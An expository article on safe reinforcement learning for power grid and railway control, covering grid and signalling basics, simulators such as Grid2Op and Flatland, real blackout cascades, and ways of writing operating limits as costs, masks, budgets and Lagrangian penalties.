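# Safe reinforcement learning for railway signalling and power grid control

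## How power grids and railways are run, and what reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the controller to stay within fixed limits while it learns. Power grids and railways are obvious candidates for it, because one bad action can disturb equipment or trains far away.

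Both industries began to organise research on reinforcement learning in 2019. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) traces their history. In the same year the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, opened the first competition on a simulated railway, described in *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020). The two industries had similar motives. SBB expected to need about 30% more transport capacity. In the Netherlands, forecasters expect electricity consumption to grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of power sources that operators can control falls by about 40% (van der Sar and colleagues, 2025).

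Power grids and railways already use several layers of control, some based on principles more than a century old. A learned policy, which maps what the controller observes to the action it takes, has to work alongside these layers.

### Frequency, voltage and line flow

Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. It is practically the same across an interconnected grid because the large generators turn in step. It also shows whether generation matches demand. When demand is higher, the generators' spinning mass supplies the missing energy, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of generation makes it rise. Turbines can be damaged by vibration outside a narrow band around their design speed, so protective equipment disconnects generators if the frequency strays too far. After a fall in frequency,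 each disconnection makes the shortage worse. In continental Europe, automatic load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid, starts at about 49 Hz.

Voltage differs from place to place, and grid companies usually hold it within 5 to 10% of its nominal value. Voltage that is too high breaks down insulation, and voltage that is too low can stall motors. As equipment draws more current to compensate for low voltage, the voltage may fall further until the grid can no longer deliver the power customers want. Operators influence voltage mainly through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth between source and equipment without doing useful work.

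The third quantity is the flow on each line. Current heats the conductor, which expands and makes the line sag towards the ground. The thermal limit is meant to prevent this and to protect transformers and cables from damage. Line loading is the flow divided by that limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. Because heating takes time, operators have some minutes to deal with a slight overload, but almost none for a severe one. They cannot simply send the power down another line, because physics determines how the flow divides among all the available paths. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others and may overload them too.

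This is the reason for N-1 security, the rule that a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical parallel lines carry all the power into a town, each at a loading of 0.6. Neither is overloaded, so a controller that responded only to existing overloads would do nothing. But if one line fails, the other must carry all the power, and its loading rises to 1.2. The operator therefore has to keep each line at 0.5 or below.

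Three layers of control manage these quantities, and they differ mainly in speed. Protection relays are the fastest. A relay measures current and voltage at its own location, detects a fault such as a short circuit, and triggers a circuit breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. It protects the equipment beside it without calculating where the power will flow after the breaker opens.

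Automatic frequency and voltage control works more slowly. Generator governors adjust output within seconds of a change in frequency, and a central controller then returns the frequency to its nominal value over several minutes. Generator voltage regulators respond within about a second, but transformers with adjustable ratios may take tens of seconds or longer.

Human operators handle what remains, on a scale of minutes to hours. Their cheapest remedy for an overload is a topology action, which reroutes power by switching a line or connecting equipment to a different busbar (a common conductor inside a substation). They can also redispatch, which means changing the planned output of generators, but producers charge for this. The last resort is load shedding, which cuts power to some customers. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues,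 2024) describes control rooms where operators must piece together information and alarms from many screens and separate applications before they can act.

There are also too many topology options to go through by hand. In a standard test grid of 14 substations, *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) counts 55 possible configurations for one substation that joins four lines, two generators and one load. In the paper's larger test grids, a single substation can have over 65,000. Operators choose from experience, and no existing method finds the best configuration for a large grid in reasonable time, which is the main reason to try a learned policy.

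### Keeping trains apart

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, and at speed it often needs a kilometre or more to stop, so drivers cannot rely on sight alone to avoid collisions. Railways therefore divide the track into sections and conventionally allow only one train in each at a time. Electrical circuits in the rails, or axle counters at both ends of a section, show whether it is free.

The interlocking is the safety system that prevents points (the movable rails at a junction) and signals from being set for conflicting routes. When a traffic controller requests a route, the interlocking checks that the track sections are free, that the points are locked in the right position, and that no other route conflicts with it. The signal can clear only after these checks pass. Engineers design the equipment to fail safely, so a broken wire or a lost power supply should put the signals to stop.

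A clear signal gives the train a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a stated point on the track. The driver reads it from signals beside the track on older lines, and from a display in the cab on lines with the more advanced levels of the European Train Control System. Automatic train protection guards against driver mistakes. In its fuller forms, an on-board computer continuously compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which it can still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

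Within those bounds, the driver chooses the speed from one second to the next. Traffic controllers work over minutes or longer, rescheduling trains after a disturbance by changing their order, timing or route. A delay to one train can force changes to many others. Mohanty and colleagues report that SBB runs more than 10,000 trains on a typical day, over a network with more than 13,000 switches and 32,000 signals. Mussi and colleagues report that rescheduling is still mainly manual, done by experienced staff using various software tools.

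People use "signalling" for nearly all of railway control, from the fixed safety logic of the interlocking to traffic management. Researchers propose reinforcement learning mainly for driving and traffic management, rather than for the interlocking. If a learned policy selects a route that would bring two trains together, a working interlocking rejects it, and the harm is delay or, at worst, a deadlock in which trains block one another and none can move. Automatic protection on the grid is less complete, because a relay that disconnects an overloaded line saves that line but pushes its flow onto neighbouring lines. Railway operators can also stop trains while they resolve a problem, whereas grid operators must keep generation and demand balanced at every moment.

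### One grid decision and one rail decision

Suppose one line on a grid has reached a loading of 1.05. The state consists of the current demand, the output of each generator, the flow on each line, and the busbar each piece of equipment connects to. The action is what the controller does in response. The controller might split a substation across two busbars so that part of the power takes another path, lower one generator's output and raise another's, or do nothing. The policy chooses among these actions, often by giving each a probability. A simulator or the real grid then moves to the next state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. Researchers usually call the controller an agent and the whole arrangement a Markov decision process, a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

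Marchesini and colleagues build their reward as a weighted sum of three parts: a positive amount for every step the grid survives, a term that grows with spare line capacity and turns negative under overloads, and a penalty for redispatch costs and energy losses. With the wrong weights, a policy can get a higher reward by accepting some overloads than by paying to remove them. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids this by giving breaches of limits their own budgets, separate from the reward.

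An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to a failure or a set end. In the same benchmark it lasts up to a month in steps of five minutes, or 8,640 decisions in 30 days. The policy should maximise the discounted return over the episode,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the present step, r₁ that of the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ has practical consequences. At five-minute steps, a reward 24 hours away is 288 steps off. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about 5.5% of its face value, and with γ = 0.999 for about 75%. The first policy would care little whether today's switching leaves the grid badly placed for tomorrow's evening peak.

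On the railway, a train may be ready to depart while the lines ahead are busy. Train release is the decision to let it enter the network. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) calls this "dispatching" and uses a policy with two actions, release or wait. The policy's input is an observation rather than the full state, and includes the number of trains, how full the map is, the time remaining, and how many cells of the train's likely paths overlap with those of trains already running. Once the train is moving, a second policy decides at junctions whether the train keeps to its planned path, deviates or stops.

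They separated the two because releases are rare and easily lost among other actions. In an earlier policy that handled everything, a train entered the network through the ordinary "forward" action, and their analysis found that fewer than 15% of forward actions were departures. Yet a single release at the wrong moment can clog a junction for many trains.

The reward for such a decision may also arrive very late. According to AIcrowd's *Flatland Environment*, the Flatland 3 simulator by default gives rewards only at the end of the episode: zero for a train that arrived on time, a negative number proportional to the delay for a late one, and a separate penalty for a train that never departed. One final score then covers hundreds of choices by dozens of trains, and the training method has to work out which choices mattered. The 2020 version was easier in this respect because it gave a train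 −1 for every step it had not yet reached its target.

That older reward makes it simple to show how learning proceeds. Many methods keep an estimate V of the return to expect from each state and correct it after every step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state that followed and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for a train's present position is −10, meaning about ten more steps to its target. The train moves, the reward is −1, and the estimate for its new position is −6. With γ = 1, these add up to a new value of −7 for the old position, and with α = 0.1 the old estimate moves from −10 to −9.7. Over many episodes, such corrections pass information about a late outcome back to the decisions that led to it. A real railway or power grid has far too many states for a table of estimates, so a neural network approximates V, the policy, or both.

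### Training in simulators

A reinforcement learning policy learns by trial and error, and it makes many mistakes early in training. On a real grid, operators can't let it black out a city to learn that an action was wrong. Training on a real network would also take too long. Mohanty and colleagues trained their basic policies for 15 million steps, on a small map with five trains. A grid controller that acted once every five minutes would need more than 140 years to take that many steps. A simulator avoids both problems, and it also lets researchers replay the same storm or breakdown with a different response, which is impossible on a real network.

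The simulator has to be fast, which makes it less realistic. SBB has a detailed physical simulation of its network, but rescheduling in it is too complex for quick experiments with new ideas, so Flatland serves as a simpler substitute. For grids, RTE developed Grid2Op, which can run on a fast approximate solver during development and on a more accurate one later.

Grid2Op usually advances in five-minute steps. The policy can switch lines, move equipment between busbars, redispatch generators, curtail wind and solar power, and charge or discharge storage. By default, it can change only one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same ones again. An emulated protection system disconnects any line whose overload is too large or lasts too long. The simulator then recalculates the flows, and the process repeats until no more lines need to be disconnected. The episode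 ends early if a load or generator is disconnected, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. The software leaves out most fast automatic control. According to the Grid2Op documentation, the demand and generation series are supplied externally and already balanced, so a policy never has to control frequency, and the environment controls voltage in the competitions. The basic rules don't require N-1 security either, though van der Sar and colleagues note that later competitions added an opponent that disconnects lines without warning. The developers describe Grid2Op as a research testbed that has not been tested in production.

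Flatland represents a railway as a grid of square cells, each with room for one train. At every time step each train receives one of five actions: forward, left, right, stop, or carry on. Trains break down at random and block those behind them. The episode ends when all trains have reached their targets or the time runs out. Flatland has no working model of interlocking or train protection; the environment does not carry out a move into an occupied cell. If two trains try to enter the same cell, it settles the conflict by the order of the trains, according to the Flatland Association's *flatland.envs.rail_env module*. A policy can therefore cause delays and deadlocks in Flatland but not collisions, so good scores are no evidence that it would keep trains apart by itself. The early competitions also did not model acceleration or braking. Version 4.0.6 added variable speed, according to the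 Flatland Association's *Environment* page, and a 2026 competition included up to 532 trains, but Castagna and colleagues still ran every train at one constant speed and set communication failures and safety issues aside.

Marchesini and colleagues think grid simulators must become more realistic before anyone deploys such methods. Most current experiments in Grid2Op and Flatland concern the slowest layer of each network, where people already have minutes to think.

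### Where a learned policy could sit

| Network | Layer | Typical time to act | Possible learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Protection relays | Fractions of a second | None; normally fixed engineering |
| Grid | Automatic frequency and voltage control | Seconds to minutes | Adjusting generators, batteries and voltage equipment |
| Grid | Human operators | Minutes to hours | Topology actions, redispatch |
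| Railway | Interlocking and automatic train protection | Seconds or less | None; normally fixed engineering |
| Railway | Driver | Seconds | Choosing speed within the movement authority |
| Railway | Traffic controllers | Minutes to hours | Rescheduling, train release |

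## How one wrong action spreads through a network

A grid operator may take ten minutes to choose a topology action, but its effects can spread through the grid in seconds. If the action overloads another line or pushes the voltage too high, protection systems disconnect equipment, and the rest of the network has to compensate for the loss. This can start a cascade, a chain in which each failure or disconnection causes the next. A grid cascade can spread through line flows, voltage or frequency, while the problem that usually spreads on a railway is delay.

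### Overloaded lines

Suppose three parallel lines carry 240 MW from a group of power plants to a city. They carry 100, 80 and 60 MW, and their thermal limits are 95, 100 and 110 MW respectively. The first line is overloaded, at 1.05 times its limit. A policy rewarded for removing overloads might switch it off, since a line out of service can't be overloaded.

The 100 MW then moves to the other two lines. Engineers calculate how much each one receives with line outage distribution factors (LODFs), which give the share of a lost line's flow that moves to each other line. Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024), in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures*, write the calculation as

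new F(ℓ) ≈ F(ℓ) + LODF(ℓ,k) × F(k)

where F(k) is the flow on line k before its removal and F(ℓ) is the flow on another line ℓ. Parallel lines share power according to their electrical properties, in this case in the ratio 5:4:3. Without the first line, the other two share its flow 4:3, so the factors are 4/7 and 3/7. The second line now carries 80 + 57 = 137 MW and the third 60 + 43 = 103 MW.

At a loading of 1.37, the second line soon trips. The old factors no longer apply, because only the third line is left to carry the power. Its flow rises to 240 MW, more than twice its limit, so it trips too and the city loses its supply.

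| Situation | Line 1 (limit 95 MW) | Line 2 (limit 100 MW) | Line 3 (limit 110 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Controller switches off line 1 | 0 | 137 | 103 |
| Line 2 trips | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Alternative: transfer reduced by 12 MW | 95 | 76 | 57 |

An operator could have cleared the overload by redispatch, lowering the output of the distant plants by 12 MW and raising that of plants near the city by the same amount. The lines would still not meet N-1 security. If the second line failed, the first would carry five eighths of the transfer, which exceeds its limit whenever the transfer is above 152 MW. Only about half of the three lines' combined limit of 305 MW is therefore safe to use.

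In a real grid, where lines form many loops, engineers derive the factors from a model of the whole network. Removing a line can lower the flow on some lines while raising it on others, so switching sometimes relieves an overload. The formula is an approximation around the present operating point and covers only line flows. Dwivedi and colleagues use it to choose which lines a policy tries switching during training, because random switching can quickly cause severe overloads and end the simulated run in a blackout.

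The failure of a single transmission line can black out a country. In Ecuador on 19 June 2024, the failure of the Milagro–Zhoray line set off further failures, and about 18 million people lost power for some three hours. Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025) cite this blackout in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, where they train a policy to halt cascades.

### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

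Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, when power lines were too lightly loaded rather than overloaded. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind caused by overvoltage.

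Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies reactive power raises it. A high-voltage line absorbs reactive power under heavy load and supplies it under light load, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Operators then use generators and shunt reactors, which are large coils, to absorb the surplus.

Before the blackout, French and Spanish operators had been dealing with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid. They followed an agreed procedure, which damped the oscillations but reduced the load on some lines. Voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Staff had to switch the reactors manually and didn't have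 time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57, 355 MW of wind and solar generation in Granada disconnected after a generator's transformer tripped. Another 727 MW of solar generation disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and one second later 928 MW of wind and solar generation followed across five provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, and more generators reached the level at which their protection cut them off.

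Spain allows up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little margin below the voltage at which generators disconnect. ENTSO-E also found many protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid.

The remaining generators did too little to hold the voltage down. Many renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant cut its output, it absorbed less, even if the voltage was already rising. Conventional plants had to help control voltage, but the rules did not specify how they should respond to fast changes, and some did not meet the existing requirements.

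Frequency began to fall at 12:33:19 as the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21, all alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

Automatic load shedding started in both countries. It counters falling frequency by reducing demand towards the available generation, but it can make high voltage worse. Disconnecting customers removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, and the lines that served them carry less power and supply more reactive power. ENTSO-E concluded that load shedding could not stop the collapse because overvoltage was driving it.

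ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and rapid reductions in generators' output. No learned controller was involved, but the event exposes a weakness in a common way of training grid policies. A reward that grows with spare line capacity, like the one Marchesini and colleagues use, would have risen as line loading fell, even though the lighter loading was helping to raise the voltage. A policy trained in the Grid2Op competitions, where the environment controls voltage, would have little chance to learn about this kind of failure.

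### Falling frequency in Great Britain

On 9 August 2019, a routine lightning strike north of London led to load shedding in 76 seconds. Protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later. The load shedding happened because generators disconnected when they should have stayed connected. The timeline below comes from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, which then operated Britain's electricity system.

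| Time | Event | Generation lost so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33–34 | Small generators (150 MW), Hornsea wind farm (737 MW) and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station (244 MW) drop out | 1,131 MW | Falling from 50 Hz |
| 16:52:34 | More small generators disconnect (350 MW) | 1,481 MW | Falling |
| 16:52:58 | Backup power halts the fall | 1,481 MW | 49.1 Hz |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine trips at Little Barford (210 MW) | 1,691 MW | Falls again after reaching 49.2 Hz |
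| 16:53:49 | Automatic load shedding disconnects 931 MW of demand | 1,691 MW | 48.8 Hz |
| 16:53:58 | Staff shut down a second gas turbine (187 MW) | 1,878 MW | Recovering |
| 16:57:15 | Operators restore normal frequency | 1,878 MW | 50 Hz |

The small generators disconnected because of protection meant to shut a generator down if its local network becomes separated from the main grid. This protection responds to a jump in the timing of the voltage wave or a rapid change in frequency, but a large disturbance elsewhere can produce both. The first losses made the frequency fall fast enough to trigger the protection at more generators, which made the national shortage worse.

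National Grid ESO was holding just over 1,000 MW of fast backup, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. On 1 July 2019, under similar conditions, an undersea cable from Belgium had failed while supplying 1,000 MW, and the frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. The August losses were larger, and 89% of the fast backup that the operator could check performed as expected. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) found that better delivery of the backup could have prevented the widespread disconnection of customers.

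Even afterwards, the investigators did not agree on how much generation had been lost. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a joint review by government, the regulator and industry, put the loss at 2,000 MW or more. The trade publication Current±'s *Blackout investigation* reports that Ofgem, the energy regulator, separately estimated a loss of 1,300 to 1,500 MW from small generators alone over the whole event. Operators had little live information about these generators, and Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) recommended considering ways to provide it. A learned policy using the same data would also have little live information about them.

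Load shedding worked this time. It cut off about 1.1 million customers, all of whom had power again within 45 minutes. Many rail passengers were delayed for far longer, although the overhead lines supplying most trains never lost power.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) traces the train shutdowns to software on two classes of train built by Siemens. When the supply fell below 49 Hz, the software disconnected the motors within 200 milliseconds. On trains with the older version, drivers could clear the fault by resetting the battery. The newer version required a technician with a laptop to reset the train after certain faults, including low supply frequency. Siemens had made this change because a driver might unknowingly restore power to damaged equipment. National Grid ESO reported that about 60 trains had shut down, but the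 rail regulator later counted 29, of which 22 needed a technician.

This precaution was reasonable for a fault inside one train. But a low supply frequency reaches every train at once, and trains with the same software respond in the same way. A learned driving policy installed across a fleet would carry the same risk. The frequency was below 49 Hz for only about 33 seconds, yet Network Rail, which runs the track, recorded 371 cancelled trains and more than 14,000 minutes of delay, most of it to trains that had nothing wrong with them.

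### Knock-on delay and deadlock

Knock-on delay is lateness that one train causes in another, for example by occupying a junction or platform that the other needs. Suppose trains pass a junction every four minutes and safe separation requires three, so each gap has one minute to spare. If the first train is five minutes late, the trains behind it are four, three, two and one minutes late, and the next one runs on time. The original five-minute delay has caused a total of ten minutes of delay to other trains.

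If trains run every three and a half minutes instead, each gap has only half a minute to spare. The same initial delay now affects nine following trains and adds 22.5 minutes of delay in total. With no spare time, the delay passes from train to train until there is a break in the timetable. Providing the extra capacity SBB expects to need is therefore partly a problem of limiting knock-on delay, because running more trains on the same track shortens the gaps between them.

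Changing the order of trains can reduce the total delay, but a poor choice can also lead to deadlock. For example, two eastbound trains may be standing in a passing loop, a short stretch of double track on a single-track line, with one train on each track. If a traffic controller then lets a westbound train onto the single track east of the loop, that train cannot enter the loop because both tracks are occupied, and the eastbound trains cannot leave because it is blocking the track ahead of them.

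The interlocking would have allowed all these moves, because none risked a collision. The mistake was letting the westbound train enter before one of the eastbound trains had left, and it became visible only several minutes later. Someone now has to reverse a train to clear the way, and any trains that have arrived behind the first ones may have to reverse too.

### The failure of Swiss traction power

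On 22 June 2005, a cascading power failure stopped almost the entire Swiss railway. SBB supplies its trains from its own electricity grid, which has dedicated power plants and is connected to the public grid and to Deutsche Bahn in Germany. That afternoon, construction work had closed one of the transmission routes out of the Gotthard region in the Alps, leaving a single line between Amsteg and Rotkreuz.

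SBB's records listed that line's capacity as 240 MW. The line itself could carry that much, but SBB (2005) found that switching equipment at one end could carry only 211.2 MW. Planners expected to send 170 MW and thought they had 70 MW in reserve, when they had about 40 MW. They discussed the risk that morning and arranged for the builders to clear the site within 20 minutes if the closed line was needed.

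At 17:08, trains running downhill in the south were feeding braking energy back into the grid. A brief peak overloaded the remaining line, and the protection system disconnected it, leaving the south with about 200 MW too much generation. The south's generators sped up beyond their limits and shut down within eight seconds, so an arrangement that needed 20 minutes could not help there.

The north lost the same 200 MW but kept running for another 27 minutes, because the German connections and other Swiss plants automatically supplied more power. Those connections were overloaded, and staff trying to restore the south missed the warnings. The control system produced about 18,000 alarms in the first hour, 3,400 of them critical. At 17:35 the German connections tripped and the north collapsed as well.

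Staff had about 20 minutes in which they could have prevented the second collapse. Three converters were still sending power from the railway grid to the public grid, and operators could have reversed them within seconds. SBB calculates that this, together with extra output from a fourth machine, would have improved the balance by 183 MW. A learned policy might have found that action sooner, but only if its data was correct. A simulator built from SBB's records would have contained the same false limit of 240 MW, and a policy trained in it would have treated a flow of 230 MW as safe.

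About 2,000 trains stopped and some 200,000 passengers were stuck on trains and in stations, most of them for hours. SBB reported that passengers and staff were never in danger. Its new procedures require staff to stabilise the part of the grid that still works before repairing the rest, and allow them to reduce demand by slowing or stopping trains. The grid took hours to rebuild in 2005. SBB's *Grid restoration within five minutes of blackout* puts the time at about five minutes from 2026 for blackouts with typical causes.

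### Why a grid has no equivalent of stopping

Stopping a train usually protects it from collision because the railway is designed around it. A stationary train occupies its section of track, and the interlocking keeps other trains out. If a learned policy fails or gives a strange instruction, the system can stop the train and give people time to decide what to do. A delay of several minutes does not normally make a collision more likely, but stopping can trap passengers in a tunnel. For this reason, SBB used diesel locomotives to pull trains out of tunnels first in 2005.

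A grid keeps changing even if its controller does nothing. Customers switch equipment on and off, the output of wind and solar plants varies, and an overloaded conductor continues to heat up. Disconnecting equipment also has consequences elsewhere in the grid, as the three-line example shows. Load shedding is the closest equivalent to an emergency stop, but it harms the customers it disconnects and does not work against every kind of failure, as the events in Spain and Portugal showed. When a learned policy fails on a grid, another working controller or a human operator has to take over immediately.

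### How blackout sizes vary

Most disturbances do not cascade. Less than two minutes before the lightning strike that led to Britain's 2019 outage, lightning hit another 400 kV line, in Northumberland. That line disconnected and returned to service without any loss of power.

A simple model helps explain how similar events can end so differently. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average, where λ is less than 1. Those failures cause more in turn, and the expected total is

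1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

If each failure causes an average of λ further failures, the average disturbance involves two failures when λ is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. Heavier loading raises λ because the remaining lines have less room for extra flow. When λ is 0.9 and the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of disturbances end with the first failure, but a small number of very long cascades bring the average up to ten.

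As λ approaches 1, the model produces a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but much more common than an exponential or bell-shaped distribution would predict. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole found this pattern in 15 years of North American blackout records (*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, 2004). Several measures of blackout size had a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size is multiplied by ten.

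If blackouts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, one above 10,000 MW is a tenth as likely as one above 1,000 MW. Under an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 MW, it would be about 8,000 times less likely. The exact factor is hard to estimate because there have been so few very large blackouts, and the tail has to end where a blackout cuts off all demand. The Iberian blackout reached that limit, at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. A policy's average score over ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to its worst failures, which researchers assess with separate measures of tail risk.

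## Writing operating limits as constraints on a learned policy

A reward combines everything into one number, so good results elsewhere can hide a breach of a limit. Engineers who train a policy for a grid or a railway therefore need to handle each operating limit separately. A cost records a breach after it happens so that the policy can learn to avoid the next one. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. A hard check tests the chosen action against a model or a safety system and rejects any action that fails.

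The table gives simplified versions of the main limits. F is the flow on a line, V is voltage, f is frequency, P is a generator's output and t is time.

| Limit | Formula | Timescale | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line loading | F(ℓ) / Fmax(ℓ) ≤ 1 | Minutes, if the overload is slight | Cost |
| Voltage band | 0.95 ≤ V / Vnominal ≤ 1.05 | Seconds to minutes | Cost, with a hard check near the level where equipment disconnects |
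| Frequency | fmin ≤ f ≤ fmax | Seconds | Hard check |
| Generator ramp | −R ≤ P(t+1) − P(t) ≤ R | Each control step | Action mask |
| Switching cooldown | t − t(last switch) ≥ T | Several control steps | Action mask |
| N-1 security | F(ℓ) + LODF(ℓ,k) × F(k) ≤ Fmax(ℓ) for every lost line k | Before each grid action | Hard check |
| Track occupancy | Trains in a section ≤ 1 | Continuous | Hard check by the interlocking |
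| Headway | t(second train) − t(first train) ≥ h | Minutes | Hard check on the proposed plan |
| Platform capacity | Trains at the station ≤ platforms | Minutes | Action mask |

Ramp limits and cooldowns are the easiest to enforce. The controller already has each generator's current output and the time since the last switching, so software can mask, or exclude, every action that would break a limit. For a generator, the mask is a narrower range of output. But a mask covers only one action at a time. In the passing-loop example, the trains deadlocked even though no single move broke a rule.

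Line loading works well as a cost because a slight overload lasting a few minutes does little harm. N-1 security is stricter and takes far more calculation. The largest grids in RL2Grid, the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, have 186 lines, so testing one action takes at least 186 outage calculations. That is manageable for the one action the policy has chosen, but these grids offer up to 73,357 topology actions, and masking all the unsafe ones would take more than 13 million outage calculations at every five-minute step.

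On the railway, the interlocking already enforces the limit on track occupancy. Replacing that limit with a penalty would let a policy accept a conflict between trains in exchange for better punctuality. Headway, the minimum time between two trains at the same point, is also worth checking at the planning stage. The signals will hold back a train that follows too closely, so a plan that ignores headway causes delays.

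### Penalties, budgets and limits at every step

The simplest way to teach a policy about a limit is to subtract a penalty from its reward:

r − w × c

where c is the cost of the step and w is a fixed weight. Suppose an overload has a cost of 1, and the redispatch that would remove it carries an expense worth 4 units of reward. With w = 3 the policy scores better by leaving the line overloaded, and with w = 5 it scores better by paying. If fuel prices then double the expense to 8, a weight of 5 favours the overload again, although the line's thermal limit is the same as before.

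There is no obvious way to choose the weights either. Marchesini and colleagues tried several values and settled on 0.1 for survival and 0.3 for overloads. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, used the same kind of reward on a smaller grid and settled on 1.0 and 0.5. Overloads had three times the weight of survival in the first project and half its weight in the second. Both sets of weights came from tuning, and a grid operator could not infer a safety rule from either.

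A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the limits apart from the reward. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every limit i

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected return, Cᵢ(π) is its expected total cost for limit i, and bᵢ is the budget for that limit. The operator can set a budget in familiar units, for example ten overloaded line-steps a month. Each limit has its own budget, so a policy cannot make up for islanding (splitting the grid into separate parts) by keeping the lines lightly loaded.

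The total cost is often discounted in the same way as the return, which can weaken a budget considerably. In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest they tried. With five-minute steps, a breach an hour away then counts for 28% as much as an immediate one, and a breach a day away counts for almost nothing. Setting the budget on the undiscounted total cost, or on the average cost per step, avoids this.

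Some limits have to hold at every step:

c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 for all t

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the action at step t. In theory, a CMDP can express this with a budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so if their expected total is zero, a breach has no chance of occurring. In practice, Gu and colleagues warn that a zero budget may lead to poor reward. On a grid where storms disconnect lines at random, there may also be no policy that never breaches a limit, and the problem then has no solution at all.

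Even with a zero budget, the policy has to learn from experience which actions are safe, and a neural network that has learned this well can still make a mistake in an unfamiliar state. For a limit that must never be broken, engineers need a shield or another check outside the policy.

### How the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty

Most training methods can maximise a single number but cannot handle a budget directly. The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a penalty whose weight changes during training. For one limit, it uses

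L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[C(π) − b], with λ ≥ 0

For each policy, λ is chosen to make L as small as possible, and training looks for the policy with the largest resulting L. If a policy is within its budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the smallest value of L is J(π), reached at λ = 0. If the policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without limit. Training therefore looks for the policy with the highest return among those that meet the budget.

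The algorithm alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to raise L, then changes λ to lower L. Raising λ by one unit changes L by −[C(π) − b], so the second update is

new λ = max(0, λ + α[C(π) − b])

where α is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, a cost of 3 and a budget of 1, λ rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. If λ was 0.5, it becomes 0.7, and each unit of expected cost now takes 0.7 off the policy's score. Once the cost is below the budget, λ falls again. If training settles, λ shows roughly how much extra return the policy could earn from one more unit of budget.

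Training often does not settle, because λ reacts late. In the example, λ is at 0.7, and we can assume that a value of 0.8 would keep the cost exactly at the budget. The policy improves and its cost falls to 2.5, 2, 1.5 and finally 1. The first three values are over the budget, so λ rises by 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and is at 1.0 when the cost reaches the budget. This is too high, so the policy becomes more cautious still and its cost drops to 0.5. Now λ falls by only 0.05 per update and needs four updates to return to 0.8. It keeps falling until the cost exceeds the budget again, and the cycle repeats. A smaller step size makes these swings smaller but leaves the policy over its budget for longer.

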